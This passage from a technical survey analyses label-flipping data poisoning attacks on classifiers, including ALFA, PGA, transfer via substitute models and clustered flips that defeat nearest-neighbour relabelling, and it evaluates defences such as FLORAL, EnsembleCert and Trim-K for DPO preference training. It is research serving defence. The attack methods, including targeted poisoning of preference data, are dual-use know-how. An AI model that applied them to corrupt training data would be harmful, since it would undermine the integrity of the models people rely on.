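The low percentages for the RBF kernel partly reflect the small training sets. On nine of the ten datasets, ALFA needed a larger share of flips with 300 training points than with 100. On covtype, the share rose from 1.4% to 3.9%. For linear SVMs, the share stayed roughly constant. Extrapolating the RBF results to a training set of many thousands of points would therefore exaggerate the danger.

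Xiao and colleagues ran a larger comparison for their 2015 paper, using 500 training points from each of five datasets and choosing $C$ and the kernel width by cross-validation. They report that, in general, the four optimised attacks raised the test error to almost 50% when 20% of the labels were flipped, while the error under furthest-first, nearest-first and random flips hardly reached 30%. They also found that furthest-first did rather well against linear SVMs. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall, but ALFA and alfa-tilt achieved similar results on two of the datasets with far less computation.

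The attacks seemed to do more damage when the learner used a non-linear kernel. In one test with 200 two-dimensional points and a curved boundary between the classes, correlated clusters flipped 20 labels and raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%, almost two extra errors per flip. Earlier theory had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF because they limit the influence of any one input. Xiao and colleagues point out that this gives no protection against an attacker who changes only labels, and that a flexible boundary is easier to distort.

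Paudice and colleagues tested their greedy attack on a linear classifier trained with hinge loss on 100 points. Flipping 20 labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 on breast-cancer data, by 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and by 4.5 on Spambase. The same absolute rise in error gives a larger multiple when the clean error is small.

### PGA against ALFA and gradient ranking

Zhao and colleagues compared how much PGA, ALFA and random flips lowered an SVM's accuracy on five datasets of 130 to 10,000 points. PGA did clearly better than the other two. On W8a, it reduced accuracy from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels, a drop equivalent to two extra errors per flip.

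They measured accuracy on the training set, which matters little for a linear model because a classifier with 57 weights cannot memorise the 4,601 emails in Spambase. It matters more for the flexible models in their transfer experiments.

The comparison also favoured PGA. Zhao and colleagues report the best of 50 PGA runs, whereas ALFA has no random start and gives the same answer each time. They left out furthest-first, which had matched ALFA on many linear SVMs, and correlated clusters, which had outperformed ALFA. They show their integrity attacks only in pictures, where 20 flips among 100 points moved the boundaries of all five victim models very close to an arbitrary target.

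PGA may not be inherently faster than ALFA either. If a sort replaces the linear program, a round of ALFA takes about as much work as an iteration of PGA. When Vasu and colleagues timed this replacement, it reduced the time per iteration only from 25 to 21 seconds, so most of the time was spent outside the linear program.

The same paper has the most direct later test of PGA, with logistic regression as the target. The table shows the error rate, in percent, before the attacks and after they flip 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels.

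| Data | Clean | PGA, 10% | PGA, 20% | PGA, 30% | sGDS, 10% | sGDS, 20% | sGDS, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 6.8 | 16.7 | 23.9 | 37.7 | 19.3 | 31.9 | 45.5 |
| Skin | 8.3 | 23.4 | 22.9 | 39.2 | 15.6 | 31.8 | 44.6 |
| Australian | 12.2 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 30.6 | 19.7 | 33.9 | 54.5 |
| Banknote | 1.9 | 9.3 | 20.2 | 32.0 | 10.5 | 22.3 | 53.5 |
| Ember | 41.1 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 52.6 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 53.9 |

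Counting a sixth dataset, Wine, sGDS did more damage than PGA in 16 of 18 comparisons, equal damage in one and less in one. Vasu and colleagues write that PGA did better on Spambase, but their table shows sGDS ahead there at every budget. However, PGA maximises an angle, while sGDS keeps the round that produces the most validation errors, which is what the table measures. Vasu and colleagues also do not say how many random starts they gave PGA.

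PGA's results show that it missed better attacks. When the budget rose from 10% to 20%, the error rate under PGA fell from 23.4% to 22.9% on Skin and from 47.1% to 45.5% on Ember. An attacker with a larger budget can always reuse the smaller attack, so the greatest possible damage cannot go down. Either PGA failed to find good angles, or good angles did not reliably predict errors, and the table doesn't show which.

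### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments often use flips that were not computed against the victim itself, and these tend to do less damage. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives results for an undefended RBF SVM on two datasets. The first has 2,000 synthetic points in two crescents, and the attack flipped the labels of points far from a linear classifier's boundary. The second consists of IMDB film reviews, each converted by a language model into 768 numbers, and the attack flipped the labels of reviews identified as influential using the language model's gradients.

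*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers logistic regression on images of digits and clothes, with label flips that do not appear to have been optimised. The next table shows some of these results beside the earlier ones.

| Source | Victim and data | Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Extra errors per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Linear SVM, W8a | 30% | 60 points | 2.0 |
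| Vasu and colleagues | Logistic regression, Spambase | 30% | 39 points | 1.3 |
| *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* | RBF SVM, crescents | 25% | 25 points | 1.0 |
| *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* | RBF SVM, film reviews | 40% | 5 points | 0.1 |
| *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* | Logistic regression, digits | 20% | 7 points | 0.4 |

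On the crescents, the SVM got almost exactly one more prediction wrong per flipped label at budgets of 15% or more. A flexible model does this when the flips fill a region of the input space, because it learns the wrong class for that region and its predictions elsewhere stay the same.

The attacks did far less damage on the film reviews, perhaps because the language model had already separated the two classes well. Similarly, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, proved that when classes follow normal distributions, linear learners can resist even the best injection of poisoned points if the classes are far apart and vary little, and the attacker is limited to a small set of permitted points. Their proof does not cover label flips or the RBF kernel, but it suggests that differences in robustness between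 datasets need not come from differences between attacks.

Some robustness figures in this literature cannot be compared with the others because the share of flipped labels a model can withstand depends on the number of classes. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that an SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels had been flipped. This could not happen with random flips between two classes, since most labels would be wrong and the model would learn the classes the wrong way round. With $k$ classes and flips spread evenly over the other classes, the right label remains the most common until the flipped share passes $(k-1)/k$, which is 75% for four classes.

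*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies a more powerful attacker, who can choose new flips at every training step. Several machines train a logistic regression together, and a server averages their gradients. Greedy flips, which are the best choice for the current step, did much more damage than the same number of random flips. They are easy to compute because flipping a label in logistic regression shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, so the attacker can rank the labels by how far each shift pushes the model in the desired direction. An attacker who must fix the labels before training can't rely on this ranking, because the best flips for one step may not be the best for the final model.

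### Attacking a substitute model

All the attacks above assume that the attacker knows which learner the victim uses. An attacker who doesn't know this still needs the training data, but can compute an attack against a substitute model and hope that the same flips also damage the victim's learner. If they do, the attack transfers.

There is some reason to expect the attacks to transfer. In the plots Zhao and colleagues made of their integrity attacks, PGA flipped very similar points whichever of five models it attacked: a linear SVM, logistic regression, a least-squares SVM, and SVMs with polynomial and RBF kernels. They then ran availability attacks with a 30% budget against the same five substitutes and tested each set of flips on eight victims, namely those five models plus a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes. The table shows part of the results, with one attack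 per row. The numbers are the victims' accuracies, so lower means more damage.

| Data | Attack computed for | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Linear SVM | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Spambase | Polynomial SVM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Spambase | RBF SVM | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
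| Skin | Linear SVM | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Skin | Polynomial SVM | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Skin | RBF SVM | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The attack on the linear SVM damaged all five models on both datasets. The attack on the RBF SVM did not transfer. On the Skin dataset, it reduced the RBF model's accuracy to 0.38 but left the linear SVM's at 0.94.

Such flips may barely change a linear model if their effects on it are small or cancel out. In logistic regression, for instance, flips affect the fitted model only through the sum of $y_ix_i$ over the flipped points. Points that an RBF model classifies confidently may lie close to the linear model's boundary, where they add little to that sum along the linear model's weight vector.

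The nearest-neighbour column, which the table above omits, does not measure transfer. Its accuracies lie between 0.69 and 0.75, and most are exactly 0.70. Zhao and colleagues used MATLAB's default of one neighbour, and the nearest neighbour of a training point is the point itself, so the classifier always returns that point's contaminated label. With 30% of the labels flipped, it agrees with the original labels on 70% of the training points, whichever labels the attacker chose to flip.

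Naive Bayes, by contrast, was easy to damage. On the Australian dataset, the attack computed for logistic regression reduced accuracy to 0.53 for logistic regression itself and to 0.33 for naive Bayes. The effect of a transferred attack thus depends on how fragile the victim is, as well as how closely it resembles the substitute.

### Are linear models better substitutes?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks on linear models generally transfer better than attacks on non-linear ones, but their experiment doesn't separate how well an attack transfers from how strong an attack PGA found. If they are right, this would help an attacker, since linear models are also the quickest to attack.

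The clearest case is the polynomial SVM on Spambase, where PGA missed a much more damaging set of flips within the same budget. The attack computed for the polynomial SVM left it with an accuracy of 0.76, while the attack computed for the linear SVM lowered the polynomial SVM's accuracy to 0.62. The polynomial attack was weak even against the model it was computed for, so it also did little harm to the other victims.

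The flips that PGA found for the linear SVM were the strongest attack on the polynomial SVM in the experiment. They also reduced the linear SVM to 0.45 and the RBF SVM to 0.55. If a better solver had found these flips when attacking the polynomial SVM, that model would have looked like a good substitute.

The problem affects more than one model. An attack that did as much damage as possible to its own model would do at least as much damage to that model as any other attack in the experiment. But in 7 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model, an attack computed against another model did more damage, although some of the differences are as small as 0.01. PGA maximises the cosine, not the number of errors, so part of the shortfall may come from its objective rather than its search.

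On Spambase and Skin, the attack computed for the RBF SVM damaged that model more than any other attack did, but it left the linear models with accuracies above 0.8. This attack was strong, so its failure to transfer is harder to explain away. On the Australian data, however, the attacks computed for the linear SVM and logistic regression both damaged the RBF model more than its own attack did, so the comparison is again unfair to the RBF substitute.

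Vasu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different solver, OGDS, which is sGDS with the linear program left in. In 14 of their 25 combinations, an attack computed for another model did more damage than the one computed for the victim, though often by very little. The most striking example comes from Ember, a malware dataset. LightGBM, a classifier built from boosted decision trees, had a clean error of 2.2%. With a 10% budget, the attack computed for LightGBM raised this to 5.3%, while the one computed for logistic regression raised it to 29%. Logistic regression classified this data poorly, with a clean error of 41%, so similarity between the two models is very unlikely to explain the result.

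The framework in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) fits these results. It names three influences on transfer: how vulnerable the victim is, how closely the substitute's gradients align with the victim's, and how smooth and stable the substitute's loss is. A gradient method is more likely to stop at a poor local optimum if that loss is irregular. The paper studies disguised inputs and injected points, not label flips, but the same could well hold for PGA. A linear substitute might then be better simply because PGA works better on it. An attacker who has only PGA could still follow the advice to use one.

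One could separate the two effects by computing the provably most damaging label flips for a linear and an RBF substitute, on training sets small enough for an exact solver, and then training each substitute on the flips computed for the other. None of these papers runs this experiment.

### Is bilevel optimisation needed against linear classifiers?

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà and colleagues argue that a bilevel solver uses more computation than is needed to attack a linear classifier. Their alternative puts new training points where one class is densest and gives them the label of the other class. It estimates the density from a separate sample, so it does not need the victim's training data and never retrains the victim's model. To reduce the computation further, it builds each new point as a weighted sum of 15 to 30 existing examples and optimises only the weights.

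The experiments used linear SVMs and logistic regression on pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of photo classes. The heuristic took a small fraction of the time that gradient-based bilevel attacks needed, and it lowered accuracy about as much, sometimes more, especially when the victim model was weakly regularised.

The evidence is good for injected points, but an attacker who can only flip labels cannot place points where the data are densest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* adapts ALFA to add real emails with reversed labels to a spam dataset. Against a defence that discards points far from the centre of their class, this attack raised the test error by only 2% with a budget of 3%. The paper concludes that changing labels alone gives an attacker little power compared with changing the inputs as well. The defence probably weakened ALFA a lot, because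 ALFA favours confidently classified points, which end up far from the centre of their new class.

The comparison in *The Hammer and the Nut* also leaves open whether solving the bilevel problem well would help. The attacks it compares against use gradient methods, which can stop at a local optimum, although Cinà and colleagues describe them as solving the problem exactly. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the true bilevel objective is highest far from the region the heuristic chooses. A heuristic that ties with a local solver may only have matched a poor solution, as furthest-first may have done when it matched ALFA.

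How much the objection matters for label flips depends on the victim and the goal. An attacker who wants to change one prediction of a strongly regularised SVM needs only a sort, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that the result is optimal. Against linear SVMs in general, furthest-first did about as well as ALFA, so it may be enough for an attacker who wants a fairly strong attack with little computation. Against RBF SVMs, ALFA needed fewer flips than furthest-first every time, which justified the extra computation.

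## Defences that solve the attacker's problem

Defenders also compute attacks, whether to test a defence, to train a model on attacked labels so that it becomes less sensitive to them, or to find the fewest flips that would change a prediction. The requirements for the solver differ between these uses.

A test gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. A defender who had tested the polynomial SVM on Spambase only with the attack that PGA computed for it would have overestimated its accuracy by at least 14 points. A test should therefore use the strongest attack available and target the learner with its defence in place. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that heuristic defences have failed against attacks that adapt to them.

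A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can change a prediction. It needs a bound that covers every attack, which no heuristic attack can supply. The bound can be loose, like the dual bound from a solver that stopped early, but it may then certify fewer flips than the model can withstand.

Training against attacks mainly needs speed, because the defender computes a new attack at every step.

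### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

An early defence from Paudice and colleagues cleans the labels before training, without computing an attack. It finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training point. If the share of neighbours with the most common label is at least $\eta$, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the point takes that label. With two classes and $\eta=0.5$, every point takes the majority label of its neighbours. Relabelling should undo flips far from the decision boundary, where most neighbours still have their true labels.

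Paudice and colleagues tested the defence against their greedy attack, which flipped 20 of 100 labels. The defence brought the error back to about its clean level on the breast-cancer data and Spambase, but left it slightly higher on handwritten digits. Without an attack, the defence raised the error slightly, probably because it relabelled some genuine points. The researchers computed the flips against the undefended classifier, and the defender chose $k$ using 100 trusted examples.

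An attacker who knows the rule can flip the labels of clustered points. Suppose 11 points of one class lie so close together that the ten nearest neighbours of each are the other ten, and $k=10$. If the attacker flips seven of them, each flipped point has six flipped neighbours and keeps its false label. Each of the other four has seven flipped neighbours, so the defence gives it the false label as well, raising the number of wrong labels from seven to eleven. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with colluding points to future work.

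### FLORAL

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* proposes FLORAL, a defence that includes an attacker in the training of a kernel SVM. FLORAL treats training as a Stackelberg game in which the model, as leader, first sets its dual coefficients $\alpha$, and the attacker, as follower, responds by flipping labels.

In each round, the attacker finds the $2q$ training points with the largest coefficients and flips the labels of $q$ of them at random. The model then takes one gradient step on the SVM's dual problem, using the flipped labels $y'$:

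$$a=\alpha-\eta\,(Q\alpha-\mathbf 1),\qquad Q_{ij}=y'_iy'_jK_{ij}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The result $a$ may break the constraints of an SVM with an unpenalised bias, so FLORAL projects it onto the set where $0\le\alpha_i\le C$ and $\sum_i\alpha_iy'_i=0$. PGA projects the attacker's flip vector, whereas FLORAL projects the defender's coefficients. The formula is similar, though:

$$\alpha_i=\min\big(C,\max(0,\,a_i-\mu y'_i)\big),$$

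where $\mu$ is the number that makes the sum zero. For two points labelled +1 and −1, with $a=(0.8,0.4)$ and $C=1$, $\mu$ is 0.2 and both coefficients become 0.6.

The rounds are fast because the attack takes little more than a sort. The attack also helps when the training data already contain false labels, because a mislabelled point often has a low margin and so a large coefficient, which makes the attacker likely to flip it back. On the two-crescents data, FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the flips already present.

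But this is not the worst attack on an SVM. Reserve points have coefficients of zero, so the attacker ignores them if enough other points are available. An earlier example showed that a reserve point can be the best one to flip, and ALFA favours such points.

### What the convergence proof covers

An equilibrium of the game is a pair of coefficients and labels that neither player's move would change. The paper proves that FLORAL converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough. Near the equilibrium, the attacker keeps choosing the same flips, so the labels stay fixed and the model faces an ordinary training problem. The proof then shows that each round multiplies the largest error in any coefficient by at most

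$$\kappa=\max_i\Big(|1-\eta K_{ii}|+\eta\sum_{j\ne i}|K_{ij}|\Big).$$

The proof assumes that the attacker always flips the $q$ points with the largest coefficients and that there are no ties. The algorithm picks at random among $2q$ points instead, so its labels can keep changing even at an equilibrium. Ties are also common in an SVM, because every error point has the same coefficient, $C$.

The proof also needs $\kappa<1$. A small enough step can ensure this only if each $K_{ii}$ is larger than the sum of the other absolute values in its row, although the paper says a small enough step is sufficient. With an RBF kernel, a point's kernel values with all the other training points must add up to less than 1. Two close neighbours are enough to violate this, and the crescents experiment had 500 training points in two dimensions.

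The local result still holds, but it needs a different argument. For fixed labels, the dual is a convex quadratic problem, and projected gradient steps of moderate size never increase the Euclidean distance to its solution. An RBF kernel with distinct training points makes that solution unique. A run that starts near the equilibrium therefore stays near it, so the flips stay the same and the coefficients converge. This argument still assumes that the attacker is deterministic and that there are no ties.

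The paper also gives a condition for convergence from any starting point. The gap between the coefficients of flipped and unflipped points must be large relative to how far a change of labels can move the model. The experiments could not have met this condition, because with their largest listed step size for the SVMs, 0.0007, it would need more than 5,000 coefficients strictly between 0 and $C$ even for a single flip.

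Even convergence would not guarantee accuracy. At an equilibrium, the model is the best response to one set of label flips, and a different set could still reduce its accuracy.

### How FLORAL did against other attacks

The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training on attacked labels, averaged over five runs. The digits are handwritten 1s and 7s. The nearest-neighbour defence appears in the paper as "LS-SVM", where "LS" stands for label sanitisation, not least squares.

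| Attack and data | Labels flipped | SVM, no defence | Nearest-neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alfa, crescents | 10% | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.902 |
| alfa, crescents | 25% | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.763 |
| alfa-tilt, crescents | 10% | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.928 |
| alfa-tilt, crescents | 25% | 0.722 | 0.791 | 0.824 |
| alfa-tilt, digits | 10% | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| alfa-tilt, digits | 25% | 0.713 | 0.526 | 0.788 |
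| Greedy, crescents | 10% | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| Greedy, crescents | 25% | 0.822 | 0.906 | 0.903 |

FLORAL beat the undefended SVM in every row, by one to ten points. It gained least against alfa, perhaps because its own attacker doesn't flip the confidently classified points that alfa tends to flip. When the greedy attack flipped only 5% of labels, FLORAL did slightly worse than no defence, at 0.954 against 0.967.

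Relabelling was much better than FLORAL against alfa at 10%. At 25% on the digits, however, it left the model's accuracy close to chance and well below the undefended SVM's. Clustered flips could cause a failure like this, but the paper does not report where the flips lay.

These accuracies come from the end of training. The paper also reports the highest accuracy reached during each run, which for FLORAL was 0.893 under alfa-tilt at 25% on the crescents. A defender would need correctly labelled data to detect that peak and stop there.

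The experiments tested all the defences on the same poisoned datasets, so the results do not show how FLORAL would do against flips chosen to defeat it. Computing such flips would be harder than attacking an SVM, because the attacker's lower-level problem would be the whole FLORAL game. That game does not have a single trained model as its solution, since FLORAL's own flips are random.

### EnsembleCert

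EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, provides a guarantee instead. It builds on Levine and Feizi's 2021 defence, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. The division doesn't depend on the labels, so each flipped label affects only one model.

Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that one label flip can change a model's vote to any class the attacker chooses. Suppose ten models vote eight to two, and the original winner keeps its place in a tie. Each changed vote narrows the lead by two, so the attacker must change four votes, and the prediction is certain to withstand three flips. The method can certify a prediction against at most five flips with ten models, and at most 500 with 1,000 models.

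EnsembleCert calculates how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote. If it takes 40 for each of the eight models in the majority, changing four votes takes 160 flips, so the prediction withstands 159 flips, rather than the three it would withstand if one flip could change a vote.

With two classes, the attacker changes the votes that need the fewest flips. With more classes, moving a vote from the winner to the rival narrows the lead by two, while moving it to a third class narrows the lead by one but may need fewer flips. If the first move takes 30 flips and the second takes 10, moving two votes to third classes narrows the lead by two with 20 flips instead of 30. Choosing one option per model is a knapsack problem, but the lead is a small whole number, so the time needed grows only with the square of the number of parts.

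The flip counts for each part come from kernel regression or from an SVM with a small enough $C$, where sorting finds the best attack. These counts are exact for two classes, but CIFAR-10 has ten, which makes them NP-hard to find, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on each count. The resulting bounds for the whole ensemble are nearly equal, and the lower bound is the guarantee.

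The CIFAR-10 experiment used kernel regression with a regularisation constant of $\lambda=100$, which corresponds to $C=0.005$. EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts, but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST with $\lambda=0.1$, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. More parts mean fewer labels in each, and eventually one flip is enough to change a model's vote, at which point EnsembleCert certifies no more than the older method.

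Weak regularisation reverses the trend. With $\lambda=0.01$ on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. Using more models helps when a few flips can change each one even if it is trained on a large part.

Voting may not be necessary. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same kind. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps correct under a given budget of label flips. For telling 1s from 7s, a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single small-$C$ SVM still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

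All these guarantees concern an attacker who targets one test point at a time. As with LabelCert, they apply to the kernel model and only approximately to a finite-width neural network.

### The price of strong regularisation

The medians exclude test points the model misclassifies on clean data. A model's median can therefore rise while its accuracy falls, and the paper's text does not give the clean accuracy for $\lambda=100$.

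Strong regularisation can cause this kind of loss. As $\lambda$ grows, the kernel regression score approaches $\frac1\lambda\sum_i y_iK_{ti}$, which is the score of a small-$C$ SVM up to a constant. The model then only compares the test point's total similarity to each class.

Suppose class A has 90 training points and class B has 10. The kernel value is 0.9 for two different points of the same class and 0.2 for points of different classes, and the test point belongs to B. With $\lambda=0.01$, kernel regression classifies the test point correctly, and five flips can change the prediction. In the limit of strong regularisation, the test point's total similarity is 18 to class A and 9 to class B, so the model wrongly chooses A. Changing that prediction takes 23 flips. The stronger regulariser has made the prediction harder to change but also wrong, and the point no longer counts towards the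 median.

The harm is not always this large on real datasets. Small-$C$ SVMs, for example, stayed competitive on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is safer than the median for choosing a model, because it counts every mistake on clean data as a failure.

### Preference training

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a defence for DPO with log-linear models. In this setting, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector. The vector's length, $s_i$, is the same whichever answer the label prefers, so the defender can calculate it before training, even if some labels are false. If the defender expects at most $B$ flips, their method, Trim-K, removes the $B$ comparisons with the largest $s_i$ and trains on the rest, without trying to identify the false labels. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

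The guarantee compares training on the trimmed, attacked data with ordinary DPO on all the clean data. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $S$ the sum of the $B$ largest lengths and $\delta$ the next largest. For any attack with at most $B$ flips, the two gradients differ by at most

$$\frac{S+B\delta}{n}+\frac{B\delta}{n-B}.$$

The first term bounds the error from discarding data, and the second bounds the effect of flips among the remaining comparisons. Dividing their sum by a lower bound on the objective's curvature gives an upper bound on the distance between the trained models. This step assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region during training, because the logistic loss flattens out far away and the two runs could otherwise drift apart indefinitely.

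However, this bound is never better than the bound without trimming. Without trimming, $B$ flips change the gradient by at most $S/n$, which is already part of the first term. If all the lengths are equal and $B$ is 30% of the data, the bound is 0.3 times that length without trimming and 1.03 times with it. Discarding data may cause much less error than the formula allows, but calculating the actual error requires the clean labels. Trimming should help most when a few comparisons have much larger $s_i$ than the rest.

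Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, 30% of which were flipped. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each trained model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean data. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match.

| Attack | Training method | Divergence from the clean model |
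|---|---|---|
| Largest $s_i$ flipped | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| Largest $s_i$ flipped | Soft trimming | 0.064 |
| Largest $s_i$ flipped | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Targeted | DPO with a regulariser | 0.130 |
| Targeted | Soft trimming with a regulariser | 0.123 |
| Targeted | Trim-K with a regulariser | 0.118 |

Trim-K removes exactly the comparisons that the first attack flips, so the model trains only on clean labels. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. The targeted attack chooses flips that push the model towards a particular set of answers. Trim-K reduced the divergence under this attack by only 9% compared with the regulariser alone.

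The defender also has to guess $B$. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more labels than the defender guessed, but guessing too high discards good data. In tests on three preference datasets, both regularised versions beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack.
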